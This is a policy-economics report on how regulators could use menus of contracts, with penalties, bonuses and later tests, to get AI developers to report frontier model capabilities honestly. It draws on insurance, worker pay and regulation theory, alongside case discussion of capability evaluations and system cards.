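# Using menus of contracts to get honest reports of AI capabilities

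## What developers know, what overseers need to know, and what a contract is

A menu of contracts is a set of deals that one party offers another, designed so that the second party's choice reveals something it knows. Economists have studied such menus since the 1970s, mostly in insurance, pay and pricing, where customers and workers know things about themselves that the other side cannot see. Companies that build advanced AI systems similarly know things about their systems that governments cannot see. They have run the tests and employ many of the people who understand the results, so a government deciding how much protection a new system needs starts largely from what they report. A government might get more honest reports by offering these companies a choice of contracts.

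In early August 2026, OpenAI was testing Astra, an unreleased model. After a few days of results, the company concluded that it could not rule out "Critical" ability in cyberattack, the level above "High" in its Preparedness Framework, which ties safeguards to capabilities. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), posted on August 7, announced that the company was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and would work with government agencies to test the model. By September 1, OpenAI had classified Astra as Critical in *Path to Astra* (2026).

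The US government reviewed Astra before its release on September 3. According to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026), the review took place under a voluntary framework, which the White House does not plan to publish, that can give officials access to a model for up to 30 days. If OpenAI had reported in August that Astra was well below Critical, officials would have had at most a month to check that claim.

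### What a capability report contains

A capability report is a developer's or evaluator's statement to an overseer of what a system can do. Developers often publish theirs as "system cards". OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is a full example. In it, OpenAI rates the model Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and chemistry, and below High in AI self-improvement. The card supports these ratings with test scores, many of which are listed with "indicative thresholds" that OpenAI uses to judge whether a score is worrying. For High in biology, where the concern is that a model could help a novice create a known threat, OpenAI ran four tests of practical laboratory knowledge.

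| Test | OpenAI's line | Astra's score | Score counting refusals as successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| Errors in published lab protocols (108 questions) | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting (60 questions) | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols (156 questions) | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

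The third row shows how much judgement goes into such a report. OpenAI trains its models to refuse some dangerous requests, so a low score may reflect the refusals and say little about what the model knows. The company therefore also counts every refusal as a right answer, and on that count Astra clears the line in three tests out of four. A developer with other inclinations could have printed 63.33% against a line of 80% and stopped there, and the figure would have been true. (The verdict might have survived anyway, since two tests clear the line on either count.)

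The cyber results also needed interpretation. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. OpenAI suspected that the model was partly drawing on memory, because in one task it failed with the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second set from 20 flaws disclosed after the model's knowledge cutoff. While working on those, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI's experts also had it attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and it produced working attacks on both. Two outside organisations, the security firm Irregular and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, ran their own tests. OpenAI cautions that evaluations are "a lower bound on potential capabilities", because better prompting, more training or longer runs might bring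 out more.

Developers sometimes judge capabilities on much weaker evidence. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the nonprofit evaluator METR, examines part of a risk report that Anthropic, a rival developer, issued in February 2026. By then, Anthropic's models were scoring at or near the maximum on most of its tests of autonomous work, and METR found that the company based its conclusion about their capabilities mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff members. An outsider would find that survey harder to repeat than a benchmark.

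These verdicts affect when developers release a model, who can use it, and which safeguards it has. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release, and at launch limited the model's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but not with novel ones, so it kept the same protections it had used for an earlier model. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

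Governments also act on capability reports, though they may not take the verdict as final. In June 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) placed that model below Critical because it had found bugs and some building blocks of an attack in two browsers, but no complete attack under the conditions tested. Officials who had seen a preview of its abilities still asked OpenAI to start with a small group of approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. OpenAI released the model widely in July, after the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested it. The legal weight of these steps is disputed, and a White House official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted".

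Developers know more about their models than overseers do, partly because they have them earlier. In *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues point out that companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with strong cyber abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it. Some models are never released. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) covers one that Anthropic's staff use heavily and that the company does not intend to release. The rest of the gap comes from developers' greater expertise, which new reporting laws take as their starting point. In *Trust but Verify*, written for the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and twelve co-authors (2026) describe California's law as trusting companies to disclose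 their evidence while public bodies check it.

### Types, contracts and hidden actions

Economists call the two sides the principal and the agent. The principal here is the *overseer*, such as a regulator, who wants the information and sets the terms. The *agent*, a developer or sometimes an evaluator, has the private information. (Software that acts on its own is always an "AI agent" in this report.) The agent's *type* is the private fact the overseer wants to learn, such as whether Astra is above the Critical line.

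A *contract* is a set of terms that fixes in advance what the agent gets or loses under each outcome the overseer can observe. *Moral Hazard* (Rasmusen 2005) explains that in the usual model, courts punish any breach that public information can prove. A developer's reward could be cash, an earlier release date or a lighter round of testing, and the penalty could be a lost deposit. Many useful contracts make the payoff depend on a *later signal*, which is evidence about the agent's type that arrives after the agent has chosen, such as a test result or an accident. A *menu* is a set of contracts from which the agent picks one, and *self-selection* occurs when agents of different types pick different contracts.

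Menus of contracts address hidden information, where the agent has observed something that the overseer has not. Arrow (1984), in *The Economics of Agency*, distinguished this from hidden action, where the overseer cannot see what the agent does. For example, a patient cannot check how diligent the doctor was, and a landlord cannot watch the tenant farm. Arrow's example of hidden information in a planned economy is close to the AI case. Factories knew how much they could produce, but the planning office did not, and the factories had reason to hide their full capacity because modest targets were easier to meet. A developer whose obligations grow with its reported capabilities may have a similar reason to hide them.

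Frontier AI involves both hidden information and hidden actions. Whether Astra can break into a hardened browser is hidden information. How hard the testers tried to get it to do so is a hidden action, and so is whether staff follow the security rules after the report is submitted. An overseer who sees a low score cannot tell whether the model is weak or the testers made little effort. A menu that gets developers to reveal what they know does not by itself make them test harder.

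A further complication is that a developer may learn its type only after signing a contract. Rasmusen distinguishes this case from one in which the agent knows its type before signing. OpenAI reached its August conclusion after a few days of new results, so if it had signed a contract in July, it probably would not yet have known its type.

### Who moves first

Suppose a developer wants officials to believe that its model is safe. It can tell them so. Rasmusen calls this a message, a statement that costs nothing to make, and keeps the word "signal" for a costly action. Signalling in this sense starts with the informed party. In the classic model, which Michael Spence published in 1973, able workers acquire education before any employer has made an offer, and employers can read something into it because studying costs the able less than it costs others. (A later signal is a different thing: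 evidence that turns up after the choice, whoever produces it.)

In screening, the uninformed party moves first by drawing up a menu, and the informed party chooses from it. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), the background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, credits Joseph Stiglitz with showing how menus can extract information. Many economists use "signalling" and "screening" interchangeably, as Rasmusen complains, but the difference has practical consequences for an overseer. An overseer can start screening, but it can only hope that a developer will signal, for example by handing its model to outside testers unprompted and letting them publish whatever they find.

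### Choosing a deductible

Car insurance is an everyday example. An insurer cannot see how likely a driver is to crash. It could ask, but nearly every driver would give a reassuring answer if it lowered the premium. Suppose the insurer offers two policies instead. Full cover costs $900 a year. The cheaper policy costs $600, but the driver pays the first $2,000 of any damage (the deductible). Suppose also that nobody crashes more than once a year and every crash does at least $2,000 of damage.

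A driver with a 5% chance of crashing can expect the cheaper policy to cost $600 + 0.05 × $2,000 = $700, so they choose it over full cover at $900. For a driver with a 20% chance, the cheaper policy costs $600 + 0.20 × $2,000 = $1,000 on average, so full cover is the better deal. The two policies cost the same on average when the chance of crashing equals the saving in premium divided by the deductible, $300 / $2,000 = 15%. Only drivers with a lower chance than that do better with the deductible.

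No driver has had to admit to driving badly. A risky driver who poses as a safe one now pays an extra $100 a year on average, and pays it through crashes, which no driver can explain away. The crash is the later signal here, and without it the menu would work no better than asking drivers whether they are safe.

Stiglitz and Michael Rothschild modelled competition between insurers, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences summarises their model. Every driver risks the same loss *d*, but some are more likely to suffer it than others. A policy consists of a premium *a* and a payout *b*, so the deductible is *d* − *b*. If the market settles at all, high-risk drivers pay more for full cover (*b* = *d*), while low-risk drivers pay less for partial cover (*b* < *d*), with a deductible just large enough to deter high-risk drivers from choosing that policy. Economists call this *separating*. The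 alternative is *pooling*, where everyone buys the same policy. Pooling cannot last in this model because a rival can always attract the low-risk drivers with a policy that suits only them. Separating leaves low-risk drivers partly uninsured, because they have to accept a deductible to show that they are low-risk, which a fully informed insurer would already know.

The parallel between insurance and AI is loose on this point, because a national regulator usually has no competitor that could force it to abandon a single rule for every developer.

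Drivers also differ in how much they dislike risk. In *Estimating Risk Preferences from Deductible Choice*, Cohen and Einav (2007) used car-insurance data to estimate both how likely customers were to make a claim and how much they disliked risk. Customers varied more in their dislike of risk than in their likelihood of a claim. So a driver may choose a high deductible because they drive carefully or because they mind risk less. A menu for AI developers would have the same ambiguity, since a developer might accept a harsh penalty because its model is weak or because its managers like taking risks.

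A simple menu might offer developers two contracts. One requires heavy safeguards from the first day and carries no later penalty. The other allows an earlier release with lighter safeguards, but the developer puts down a large deposit and loses it if a later test or incident shows that the model is above the threshold. A developer that knows its model is well below the threshold gives up little by paying the deposit, while one that knows its model is dangerous has a good deal to lose. Whether they would choose different contracts depends on the size of the deposit, the odds that the evidence surfaces, and whether developers know if their models are above the threshold.

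There is no direct evidence on whether a frontier AI developer's choice from such a menu would reveal what a direct question would not, because no overseer appears to have offered one. The case for trying a menu rests so far on theory and on the results of menus in other fields.

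## How pay schemes sort workers by ability

Employers have a problem much like the insurer's. Job applicants usually know more than the employer about how fast or how well they work, and few admit to being slow. Economists have studied whether pay schemes can reveal this information, first in theory and then at a windshield-repair company, in a university laboratory and in about 400 schools.

A *piece rate*, a fixed sum for each unit a worker produces, can raise a firm's output in two ways that are easy to confuse. People may work harder than they would for a wage, and the piece rate may appeal more to people who were already productive, which is self-selection. The firm gains from both, but an overseer using a menu to learn about AI systems would mostly care about self-selection. The most useful studies are therefore those that separate it from effort.

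### Two workers, a wage and a piece rate

Joanne Salop and Steven Salop proposed in 1976 that firms could use pay to screen workers. In their model, firms did not know how soon a worker would quit, and pay that rose with time in the job discouraged people who did not plan to stay. Edward Lazear made a similar argument about ability in 1986.

Suppose two people install windshields. One can install two a day and the other five, and both know it. One firm pays $160 a day regardless of output, and another pays a piece rate of $50 per windshield. The slow installer would earn $100 a day on the piece rate, so they take the daily wage. The fast installer would earn $250 a day on the piece rate, so they take that instead.

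Piece rates usually mean harder work, which is a cost to the worker. Dohmen and Falk (2011), in *Performance Pay and Multi-dimensional Sorting*, derive the dividing line between the two choices. A worker who does not mind risk should take the piece rate if their daily output is above

(fixed wage + cost of the extra effort) / piece rate.

If an installer needs $20 a day to make up for the extra effort, the line is ($160 + $20) / $50 = 3.6 windshields a day. A higher wage raises the line and a higher piece rate lowers it, so employers have some control over which installers fall on each side.

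The choice also affects the firm that pays a wage. Suppose each windshield brings in $55 before wages. With both installers, the firm would take in $385 a day and pay out $320. With only the slow one, it takes in $110 and pays out $160, so it has to cut the wage or close. The slow installer did better when nobody could tell the two apart. (Many firms pay wages anyway, partly because measuring each worker's output costs money.)

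### The Safelite study

Safelite, an American company that repairs and replaces car windshields, switched its installers from hourly wages to piece rates in the mid-1990s. In *Performance Pay and Productivity*, Lazear (2000) found that output per worker rose by 44% and that profits rose too. His 1996 working paper had estimated the gain at 20% to 36%, depending on what he held constant. In that paper, he also found that differences in output between workers grew, as the theory predicts when fast workers have a reason to work at full speed.

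According to the summary in *Incentives and Selection* (Castro-Pires and Georgiadis, 2026), roughly half of the 44% came from existing installers working harder and the other half from more productive people joining the firm. Comparing the same installers before and after the change gives an estimate of the effect of effort, since their ability presumably changed little.

Safelite, however, changed its installers' pay scheme instead of offering them a menu, and workers could respond by joining, staying or leaving. Managers had planned to cut the guaranteed minimum wage by 30%, but they left it unchanged because they feared resignations and a union drive, so slow installers lost nothing by staying. The study also covers only one firm, which chose when to change its pay, so something else that happened at the same time could explain part of the gain.

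### A choice of contracts in the laboratory

Dohmen and Falk avoided both problems in an experiment that measured ability first and then let each person choose a contract. They recruited 360 students at the University of Bonn to multiply one-digit numbers by two-digit numbers in their heads. Each student first worked for five minutes at 10 points (€0.17) per correct answer. The students then guessed how many of the other 19 people in their session had done better, and earned a bonus if they were right or nearly right.

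Each student then chose between a fixed payment of 400 points and a variable scheme for another ten minutes of the same work. For a third of the students, the variable scheme was the same piece rate as before. For another third, it was a tournament against one other student, in which the winner got 1,300 points and the loser nothing. The rest could share revenue with a partner, splitting 10 points per correct answer equally. Leaving effort aside, the piece rate is better than the fixed payment for anyone who expects more than 40 correct answers in ten minutes, or about 20 in five.

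| Variable scheme on offer | Share who chose it | Earlier five-minute score: variable / fixed | Output in the next ten minutes: variable / fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Piece rate | 60.8% | 27.3 / 13.8 | 60.6 / 29.5 |
| Tournament | 50.0% | 26.0 / 16.4 | 61.1 / 36.1 |
| Revenue sharing | 63.3% | 25.9 / 14.9 | 57.9 / 33.8 |

Students who chose variable pay were far more productive before they chose it, so most of the later gap in output reflects this existing difference rather than the pay scheme. In the piece-rate group, doubling the five-minute scores from before the choice gives 54.6 answers for those who chose the piece rate and 27.6 for those who chose the fixed payment, a gap of 27. The actual gap over the ten minutes after the choice was 31.

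Dohmen and Falk also asked what the students would have chosen if the fixed payment had been different. Everyone preferred the piece rate to a fixed payment of 50 points, and almost nobody preferred it to one of 800. As the payment rose between those amounts, the students who switched to it were typically the least productive of those still on the piece rate, which is what the formula predicts.

Students' choices depended on their willingness to take risks and their confidence as well as their ability. Each extra correct answer in the five-minute test made a student 4.4 percentage points more likely to choose the piece rate. Each extra point on an eleven-point scale of willingness to take risks made a student 5.3 points more likely to choose the piece rate and 8.7 points more likely to choose the tournament. Among equally productive students, those who ranked themselves one place higher were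 about 3 points more likely to enter the tournament, although the evidence for this is fairly weak. Men chose variable pay more often than women (69.8% compared with 46.4%), mostly because of differences in productivity and attitudes to risk.

Risk attitudes affected the piece-rate choice more among students close to the dividing line. Very fast students gain from the piece rate and very slow ones lose, however cautious or bold they are. If AI developers behaved similarly, their choices would be least informative about models close to a danger threshold, where an overseer may most need the information.

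The experimental task was artificial and lasted ten minutes, so Dohmen and Falk also checked the pattern in a large survey of German adults. More productive and more risk-tolerant workers were again more likely to have performance pay. The survey is weaker evidence of cause than the experiment, but its results make it less likely that the pattern holds only for students doing arithmetic.

### Teachers in Pakistan and Rwanda

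Teaching is a harder case because the quality of a lesson is harder to measure than the number of windshields installed. Two large experiments tested whether performance pay attracts better teachers, and their results differ.

Brown and Andrabi (2020), in *Inducing Positive Sorting through Performance Pay*, studied 7,000 teachers in 243 private schools in Pakistan. They combined data on teachers' choices of contract with a randomised trial of performance pay. Teachers with high "value added", whose pupils' results improved more than those of other teachers' pupils, preferred performance pay and moved towards schools that offered it. So did teachers who responded more strongly to incentives. A teacher's choice of contract therefore carried information about both how good they already were and how much better they would teach under performance pay.

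In *Recruitment, Effort, and Retention Effects of Performance Contracts for Civil Servants*, Leaver, Ozier and colleagues (2020) report an experiment in Rwanda that randomised teachers' pay twice. They began with 18 job markets, each covering one group of subjects in one district. In seven markets, they advertised a bonus of 100,000 francs, about 15% of a year's salary, for the top fifth of teachers. In another seven, they advertised a fixed bonus of 20,000 francs for every teacher, which costs the same on average. The remaining four had a mixture of the two.

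After the recruits had started work, the researchers randomly assigned each of 164 schools to one of the two contracts, regardless of which one its recruits had applied for. They added a retention bonus of 80,000 francs so that nobody would lose by the switch, and no recruit refused the new terms. The researchers could then compare teachers who had answered different advertisements but now worked under the same contract, and any difference between them should come from selection. Comparing teachers who had answered the same advertisement but now worked under different contracts gives the contract's effect on effort.

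| | Pakistan | Rwanda |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | 7,000 teachers, 243 private schools | 18 job markets, 164 primary schools |
| Evidence on selection | Teachers' choices of contract and movement between schools | Applicants and recruits under different advertised contracts |
| Ability | Teachers with higher value added preferred performance pay | No detectable difference in measured skill |
| Response to incentives | Strong responders preferred performance pay | No sign that it attracted strong responders |

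The Rwandan advertisements made no visible difference to applicants' final exam scores at teacher-training college. The average score was 0.53, and the estimate rules out a shift of more than 0.02 in either direction. New recruits also did about equally well at marking a pupil's exam script. But when given 2,000 francs to divide between themselves and school supplies for pupils, teachers who had applied for the performance bonus gave away a share about 10 percentage points smaller. Leaver and colleagues used this game to measure intrinsic motivation, but found no significant link between what teachers gave and how much their pupils learned.

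By the second year, performance pay had raised pupils' learning by 0.20 standard deviations, of which 0.16 came from effort and 0.04 from selection. The 95% confidence interval for the selection effect runs from −0.05 to 0.16, so the true effect could be zero or as large as the effort effect. Some of the paper's additional analyses suggest that recruits were better in the second year, perhaps with strengths that neither exam scores nor the marking exercise measured, but the main test does not establish this.

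Teachers faced different choices in the two experiments, which may explain part of the disagreement. The Rwandan applicants were mostly deciding whether to teach at all. Recent graduates in salaried jobs outside teaching earned almost 30% more than those who taught, while the expected value of the performance bonus was about 3% of salary. Even a graduate who was sure of being an excellent teacher might have sought other work. Recruits were also about 26 years old on average, and some may not yet have known how well they would teach.

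### When stronger incentives attract the wrong people

Castro-Pires and Georgiadis show that performance pay can make a workforce less able even if able workers gain more from it. In their model, high-skilled and low-skilled workers each compare a job with their *outside option*, the best alternative they have. A better-paid contract brings in more of both. The share of high-skilled workers rises only if

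(new high-skilled applicants / existing high-skilled applicants) > (new low-skilled applicants / existing low-skilled applicants).

For example, suppose 80 high-skilled and 20 low-skilled people apply for a job. When the firm adds a generous piece rate, 20 more high-skilled and 10 more low-skilled people apply. High-skilled applications rise by 25% and low-skilled ones by 50%, so the high-skilled share falls from 80% to 77%. This could happen if many low-skilled workers had alternatives only slightly better than the old contract, while most high-skilled workers who might want the job had already applied.

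Castro-Pires and Georgiadis prove that any small change in pay that helps both high-skilled and low-skilled workers, or hurts both, would make selection worse under some pattern of outside options. An employer who knows nothing about those options can be sure of an improvement only if the change helps the high-skilled and hurts the low-skilled. The employer can try to do this by raising the piece rate while cutting the basic wage. In one version of their model, this works if workers do not mind risk and the firm sets the cut so that average pay would stay the same if nobody changed their effort. If workers dislike risk enough, the less certain income can put off the high-skilled as well. Employers may also find the cut hard to carry out, as Safelite did with its minimum wage.

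Firms rarely know their applicants' alternatives, so Castro-Pires and Georgiadis offer a simpler test. The firm gives applicants the same screening exam before and after the change in pay, and compares the share who pass. High-skilled applicants pass more often, so the pass rate rises if selection has improved and falls if it has worsened. In the example, suppose 90% of high-skilled and 50% of low-skilled applicants pass. Then 82 of 100 applicants pass before the change and 105 of 130, or about 81%, pass after it, so selection has worsened. The firm can tell this from the two pass rates alone, but to work out how much selection has changed, it also needs to know how often each group passes.

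The test depends on the exam measuring the relevant skill. In Rwanda, the near-identical exam scores suggest no change in selection on whatever the college exams measure, but those exams could miss a talent for teaching that shows only in a classroom.

The result is about who applies, and it does not show that people already facing two contracts would choose the wrong one. It would matter for an AI menu if developers were free to ignore the menu, because an overseer that made the terms attractive to everyone might mostly bring in developers with little to offer.

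### Conditions behind successful sorting

A choice between contracts can reveal only what the person choosing believes, so pay schemes sort workers by ability only if workers know how good they are. The students in Bonn had just spent five minutes on the task, at the same piece rate that some of them would later be offered, and their guesses about their rank matched their true rank fairly well (a correlation of about 0.7). An overconfident student enters the tournament for the same reason as an excellent one, and a developer that has misjudged its own model would choose the wrong contract in good faith.

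The employer also needs a measure of output that tracks what it wants. Windshields and sums are easy to count. Lazear and Oyer (2007), in *Personnel Economics*, review what happens when the measure is poor. If output depends heavily on luck, workers who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it, so firms have reason to weaken the incentive. If workers can raise the measured figure without doing better work, some will. Teachers who earn bonuses for test results may drill pupils on tested material at the expense of reasoning. The Rwandan contract tried to limit this by also rewarding attendance, lesson planning and classroom practice. A poor measure distorts sorting as well as effort, because it attracts people who are good at producing the measured figure.

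The studies' main findings are also averages over many workers, and individual choices were much less reliable. In the Bonn piece-rate group, about 60% of the men and 40% of the women who had solved 15 to 19 problems in five minutes took the piece rate, though they were below the level at which it should have been worth taking. Some may have expected to speed up. An employer can tolerate such mistakes if the workforce improves overall, but a regulator that has to decide about one developer's model can't rely on errors averaging out.

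Finally, able workers had a reason to show their ability, because it earned them more money. This is not true of every piece-rate job. Lazear and Oyer describe a 1987 model by Robert Gibbons in which only the workers know how hard the job is. If the firm cannot promise to ignore what it learns from their output, it may lower the piece rate after seeing them work fast, so workers hold back. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*, and Gibbons argued that it contributed to the decline of piece rates, which were common at the end of the nineteenth century. Like the factories in Arrow's planned economy, AI developers may have the same reason to hold back.

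## How a menu can make honesty the best choice

A developer with a dangerous system, unlike a fast installer, loses by revealing what it knows, because reporting the danger means paying for safeguards. To get an honest report, the overseer has to offer terms that would leave the developer worse off if it hid the danger than if it reported it. In the 1970s and 1980s, economists worked out the conditions under which such terms exist, and a small example can show most of what they found.

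### The two-track example

Suppose that releasing a new system is worth 100 to its developer (in millions of dollars, say) and that safeguards cost 30. The developer knows whether the system is above a danger threshold. The overseer does not know, and offers two contracts:

- Declare the system "above the threshold", pay for safeguards and release it.
- Declare it "below the threshold" and release it without safeguards, but pay a penalty *F* if a later test flags it as dangerous.

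The test flags a dangerous system with probability 0.6 and a safe one with probability 0.05. Suppose also that developers care only about their average payoff. With a penalty of 100, they can expect the following.

| | Declares "above" | Declares "below" |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous system | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 0.6 × 100 = 40 |
| Safe system | 100 − 30 = 70 | 100 − 0.05 × 100 = 95 |

Both developers do best by telling the truth. Without the penalty, both would declare "below" and collect 100, and the overseer would learn nothing.

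Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing*, studied a similar arrangement for a company whose prices a regulator controls. The regulator audits the company when it reports high costs, which would justify a high price, and orders a refund if the audit finds lower costs. In both cases, the overseer checks the report that a dishonest agent would want to make. In the two-track example, nobody gains by falsely declaring a safe system dangerous, so the overseer can test only the systems declared "below".

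### Which penalties work

Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, call a menu *incentive compatible* if each type likes the contract meant for it at least as much as any other. Let *U*(θ, *c*) be the payoff of type θ under contract *c*, and let *c*(θ) be the contract meant for that type. The menu is incentive compatible if, for every pair of types θ and θ′,

*U*(θ, *c*(θ)) ≥ *U*(θ, *c*(θ′)).

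The two-track example has two types, so there are two conditions to check:

- Dangerous system: 100 − 30 ≥ 100 − 0.6*F*, so *F* must be at least 50.
- Safe system: 100 − 0.05*F* ≥ 100 − 30, so *F* must be at most 600.

Any penalty between 50 and 600 therefore separates the two types. At exactly 50 or 600, one of the developers is indifferent, and economists usually assume that it then tells the truth, since a tiny change in the penalty would give it a reason to. The value of release doesn't affect the developer's choice, because it gets 100 whichever declaration it makes.

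If the test catches only one dangerous system in ten, the lowest workable penalty rises to 30 / 0.1 = 300, and the range shrinks to between 300 and 600. If it flags dangerous and safe systems equally often, with probability 0.05, both limits are 600. Both developers are then indifferent at 600 and make the same choice at any other penalty, so no penalty separates them.

The ratio of the highest workable penalty to the lowest equals the test's detection rate divided by its false-alarm rate. This ratio is 12 in the original example and 2 when the detection rate falls to 0.1. A test that flags 90% of dangerous systems is therefore useless for this purpose if it also flags 90% of safe ones.

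Within the range, a low penalty is better for developers of safe systems, who are sometimes penalized by mistake. A penalty of 50 costs them 2.5 on average, and a penalty of 300 costs them 15. But a penalty of 50 works only if the detection rate is at least 0.6. If the rate is 0.5, the penalty has to be at least 60, and a developer facing a penalty of 50 would hide a dangerous system. A penalty of 300 would work at any detection rate down to 0.1.

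The overseer could also test only some of the systems declared "below". If it tests half of them at random, the chances of a flag fall to 0.3 and 0.025, and the penalty has to be between 100 and 1,200. Armstrong and Sappington (2005), in *Recent Developments in the Theory of Regulation*, point out that very rare audits are enough if nothing limits the penalty. In practice, something usually limits it. Testing one system in ten would require a penalty of at least 500, which is five times what the release is worth, and a developer might be unable to pay that much.

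### Why developers would take part

Developers also have to prefer the menu to walking away. This is the *participation constraint*. If *U*₀(θ) is what type θ gets by refusing every contract, then for every type

*U*(θ, *c*(θ)) ≥ *U*₀(θ).

If refusing means not releasing the system, *U*₀ is zero. The developer of a dangerous system gets 70 by taking part, and the developer of a safe one gets more than zero as long as the penalty is below 2,000, so both would take part. But suppose developers could release in another country, with no safeguards or tests, for a payoff of 80. With a penalty of 100, the developer of a safe system would stay and get 95. The developer of a dangerous one would leave, because staying is worth only 70, and the overseer could no longer monitor the systems it was most worried about.

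An overseer may instead want some developers to stay out of the market. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (Singh, Rodemann and colleagues, 2026) models a market in which AI providers pay an entry fee and choose a licence, and the price they may charge depends on test evidence. The regulator tries to choose licences under which providers that comply with its rules can expect to recover the fee and those that break them cannot. In the two-track example, an overseer could get a similar result by withdrawing the "above" contract. With a penalty above 167, developers would then expect a loss from releasing a dangerous system, because 0.6 × 167 is just over 100, but developers of safe systems would still release theirs.

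### The single-crossing condition

The two-track menu works because the penalty is a bigger threat to a developer with a dangerous system than to one with a safe system. More generally, types have to differ consistently in how much of one contract term they would give up for another. Economists call this the *single-crossing condition*. In the example, a developer's expected payoff is

100 − *s* − *pF*,

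where *s* is what it spends on safeguards and *p* is the probability that the test flags its system. To reduce the penalty by 1, the developer of a dangerous system would spend up to 0.6 more on safeguards, but the developer of a safe system would spend only 0.05 more.

With *F* on the horizontal axis and *s* on the vertical axis, the combinations a developer finds equally good lie on a line with slope −*p*. The line is steeper for a dangerous system, so it crosses the line for a safe system only once. If *p* is the same for both systems, the lines are parallel, and both developers always rank the contracts in the same order.

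Other menus rely on similar differences. Risky drivers will pay more than safe ones for extra insurance cover, and fast installers gain more than slow ones when the piece rate rises. In Laffont and Martimort's main model, a supplier produces *q* units at a cost of θ each and receives a payment *t*, so its payoff is *t* − θ*q*. A high-cost supplier needs more money for each extra unit than a low-cost one does. For a general cost function *C*(*q*, θ), the equivalent condition is that the cost of one more unit rises with θ, or *C*<sub>*q*θ</sub> > 0.

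This puts a limit on what any menu can do. Suppose a low-cost supplier should choose (*t*₁, *q*₁) and a high-cost one (*t*₂, *q*₂), with unit costs θ₁ < θ₂. Incentive compatibility requires

*t*₁ − θ₁*q*₁ ≥ *t*₂ − θ₁*q*₂ and *t*₂ − θ₂*q*₂ ≥ *t*₁ − θ₂*q*₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (θ₂ − θ₁)(*q*₁ − *q*₂) ≥ 0. Because θ₂ is greater than θ₁, *q*₁ must be at least as large as *q*₂, so no set of payments can get the high-cost supplier to produce more than the low-cost one.

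It also matters which system's safeguards cost more. A more capable AI system may be more expensive to make safe, perhaps because safeguards block uses that customers would pay for. Suppose safeguards cost 90 for the dangerous system and still 30 for the safe one, and the detection rate is 0.1. The developer of the dangerous system will now declare "above" only if the penalty is at least 900, but the developer of the safe system will declare "below" only if the penalty is at most 600. With a penalty of 700, both make the wrong declaration. The developer of the safe system pays 30 for safeguards to avoid an expected penalty of 35, while the developer of the dangerous one accepts an expected penalty of 70 to avoid paying 90.

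### The revelation principle

According to the *revelation principle*, whatever an overseer can achieve with a complicated scheme, it can also achieve by asking the agent for its type and attaching terms that make the true answer the best one for the agent. It therefore doesn't need a long questionnaire, several rounds of negotiation or a sliding scale of safeguards.

To prove this, suppose an agent can send any message *m* from some large set and gets the terms *g*(*m*) in return. Each type θ sends the message that is best for it, *m*\*(θ). Now replace this scheme with a menu that directly gives an agent the terms *g*(*m*\*(θ)) if it reports type θ. An agent of type θ that falsely reports θ′ gets *g*(*m*\*(θ′)). It could have had those terms under the old scheme by sending *m*\*(θ′), but it preferred to send *m*\*(θ). So it now does best by reporting its true type.

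Gibbard, Myerson and others proved versions of this in the 1970s. Laffont and Martimort trace the name to *Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982), and Singh and colleagues apply the principle to a regulator and an AI provider. With two types, an overseer never needs more than two contracts. The principle also implies that if no two-contract menu can separate dangerous systems from safe ones, a longer interview that leads to the same kinds of fines and safeguards will not separate them either.

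### A bonus instead of a penalty

Suppose the overseer cannot impose penalties and offers a bonus *B* instead. A developer that declares "above" pays for safeguards as before, but now the overseer tests its system and pays the bonus if the test confirms that the system is dangerous. A developer that declares "below" skips the safeguards and faces no test. The conditions become:

- Dangerous system: 100 − 30 + 0.6*B* ≥ 100, so *B* must be at least 50.
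- Safe system: 100 ≥ 100 − 30 + 0.05*B*, so *B* must be at most 600.

These are the same limits as before, but now the overseer pays. The smallest workable bonus is 50, and the test confirms 60% of dangerous systems, so the expected cost is 0.6 × 50 = 30 per dangerous system. A weaker test would require a larger bonus, but the expected cost would be the same. With a detection rate of 0.1, for example, the bonus would have to be 300, and 0.1 × 300 = 30.

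The cost comes from what the developer can get by lying. It can collect 100 by declaring a dangerous system "below", so an honest report must also earn it 100. Safeguards leave it with 70, so the overseer must pay the other 30. If the overseer could see the danger, it would order the safeguards and the developer would get 70. The extra 30 is an *information rent*, which the developer earns because it knows something the overseer does not. Only the developer of a dangerous system gets it, because the developer of a safe one has nothing to gain by lying.

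A bonus also weakens the incentive to build safer systems. With a penalty of 50, a safe system is worth 97.5 to its developer and a dangerous one is worth 70. With a bonus of 50 instead, both are worth 100, and with a larger bonus the dangerous system is worth more.

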